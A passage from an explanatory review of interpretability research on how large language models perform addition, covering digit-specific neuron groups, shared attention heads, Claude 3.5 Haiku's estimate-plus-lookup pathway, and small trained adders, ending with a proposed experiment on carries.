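In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found groups of MLP neurons that specialise in the units, tens or hundreds. They selected neurons whose activity best distinguished the digit pairs in one column, then copied a whole group's activity from one question into another. For example, copying the units group from 261+512=773 into 347+231=578 should change only the last digit, giving 573.

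In Llama 3 8B, this intervention produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures ranged from 15% to 33.5%. When an intervention succeeded, it usually did not change the other digits. However, an average group contained 60% of the neurons in each layer, so the groups are not small circuits.

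The main tests used only sums without carries. When the researchers copied a units group from a question with a carry, Llama 3 8B tended to write the new units digit without adding 1 to the tens, so the carry must depend at least partly on something outside the group. In Gemma 2 9B, however, Baeumel and colleagues transferred a carry by copying the tens group from 347+482=829 into 347+231=578 while the model was writing the hundreds digit. The probability of 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. The 6 was not copied from the other answer, whose hundreds digit was 8.

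Both results may be right, because the models write numbers differently. Llama 3 writes all three digits at once, so its tens neurons have to help produce a tens digit. Gemma writes only the hundreds digit at that step, so it needs the tens only to determine whether they produce a carry.

Addition and subtraction use largely different neurons in Llama 3 8B. Among the 100 highest-ranked neurons per layer, the overlap was 19% for the units, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. Two random sets of 100 would overlap by less than 3%, so the two operations share more neurons than expected by chance.

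Attention heads seem to be less specialised. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) replaced each head's activation in LLaMA2-7B with its activation on a sentence without a calculation, such as "42 nothing 34" instead of "42 plus 34". Fewer than 5% of the heads had a large effect on the answer, and the important ones could be shared by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Some attended to the numbers and others to the operator. MLPs in later layers then moved the model's state towards the answer.

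These findings are compatible. Every operation needs the same two numbers, but 7+3 and 7−3 have different answers, so it makes sense for the heads to be shared more than the neurons. Quirke and colleagues' mixed networks also used the same heads to fetch digits for addition and subtraction, with another head for the operator and the sign. The findings about heads and neurons come from different models, but *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B, the model in the neuron comparison, has three heads that matter for all four operations and others that matter only for some.

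The heads may do more than fetch numbers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) splits the attention of Llama 3.1 8B into simpler units and finds that each arithmetic unit fetches certain numbers according to several unrelated heuristics. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* similarly describes the neurons as a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, who examined only a small sample of neurons, suggest that many of these heuristics are pieces of digit-by-digit processing. For instance, one neuron that responds to even results belongs to the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds group.

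### Estimates and lookup tables in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers found a different method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how the model adds 36 and 59 by splitting its activity into features, which are patterns that respond to recognisable properties of the input or output.

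One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Another computes the last digit exactly, using a feature that acts like a lookup table entry: numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The lookup entry does the same job as base add, but the tens digit comes from the estimate, without a separate step that carries a 1. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the ordinary method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

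The lookup feature is also active outside written sums. In one text, the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number, 36. Replacing the feature for 6+9 with the one for 9+9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, so the feature affects the answer.

Tokenisation, the way a model splits text into tokens, may explain part of the difference from the small networks. A staircase can pair $D_1$ with $D'_1$ only if each digit has its own position. Llama 3 reads a number such as 147 as a single token, so no head can fetch the 4 by its position, and the model has to extract the digits from a vector that represents the whole number. It also has to resolve all the carries in a single step to write 402 as one token, whereas Gemma can leave the lower digits for later. But tokenisation doesn't explain everything, since Mistral and Gemma read separate digits and still fail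 on cascades that small adders handle.

### Base add and carry as a guide to training

The July 2026 paper *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* trains small transformers from scratch, most with one layer, on 5,000 batches of 64 questions. Despite its title, it doesn't tune a pretrained language model. It divides addition into base add, make carry and sum-is-nine, then looks for similar subtasks in multiplication and division.

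Accuracy on 10,000 random addition questions rose from 89.1% with one head to 98.7% with two, 99.9% with three and 100% with four or more. If these figures are for whole five-digit answers, the last two are surprisingly high. The two-column rule should fail on about 135 of the questions, and Quirke and colleagues found that extra heads did not help their one-layer networks with long cascades. The paper itself states that attention to three neighbouring columns is not enough for such cascades, so it does not explain the high accuracy.

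The researchers then tried three strategies that they compare to human learning: reversing the digits so that the lowest comes first, adding layers, and training on written intermediate steps. On five-digit multiplication, the basic network got 0% right. More layers raised this to 79.1%, intermediate steps to 80.2%, and all three strategies together to 100%. Reversing the digits had no effect by itself. In division, which starts with the highest digit, reversing them reduced the deeper network's accuracy from 65.1% to 30.1%.

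These experiments show that the order and number of steps matter, but they don't test whether a language model contains the subtasks. The paper suggests that language models do poorly at arithmetic because their training data contains little of it and presents it in an unhelpful order, but it doesn't test either explanation on a language model.

### The missing carry test

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, also from 2026, describes a model that adds numbers on several circles in parallel to work out a month. For 6+8, one circle gives the remainder after division by 5, and another gives the remainder after division by 10, which is 4, the base add result. Moving the model's state along all the circles at once gives some causal evidence that the model uses them.

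Carrying remains the main gap in the evidence. The November 2026 paper *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* argues that no earlier study had found a representation that could change an answer digit, update the resulting carry correctly and leave the rest of the calculation intact. Most earlier studies did not consider questions with carries. The interventions on digit groups are consistent with the paper's claim, since the one in Llama 3 8B changed the digit without the carry, and the one in Gemma 2 9B transferred a carry while the model was writing a different digit.

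None of these studies has repeated the test that gave the strongest evidence in the small adders. Researchers could give a model that writes one digit per token, such as Gemma 2 9B, the sums 1555+448 and 1555+441, which equal 2003 and 1996. They would then copy only the suspected carry signal from one run to the other while the model writes the thousands digit. If the model resolves cascades as the small adders do, that digit should change by exactly 1, even though the tens and hundreds digits are the same in both questions.
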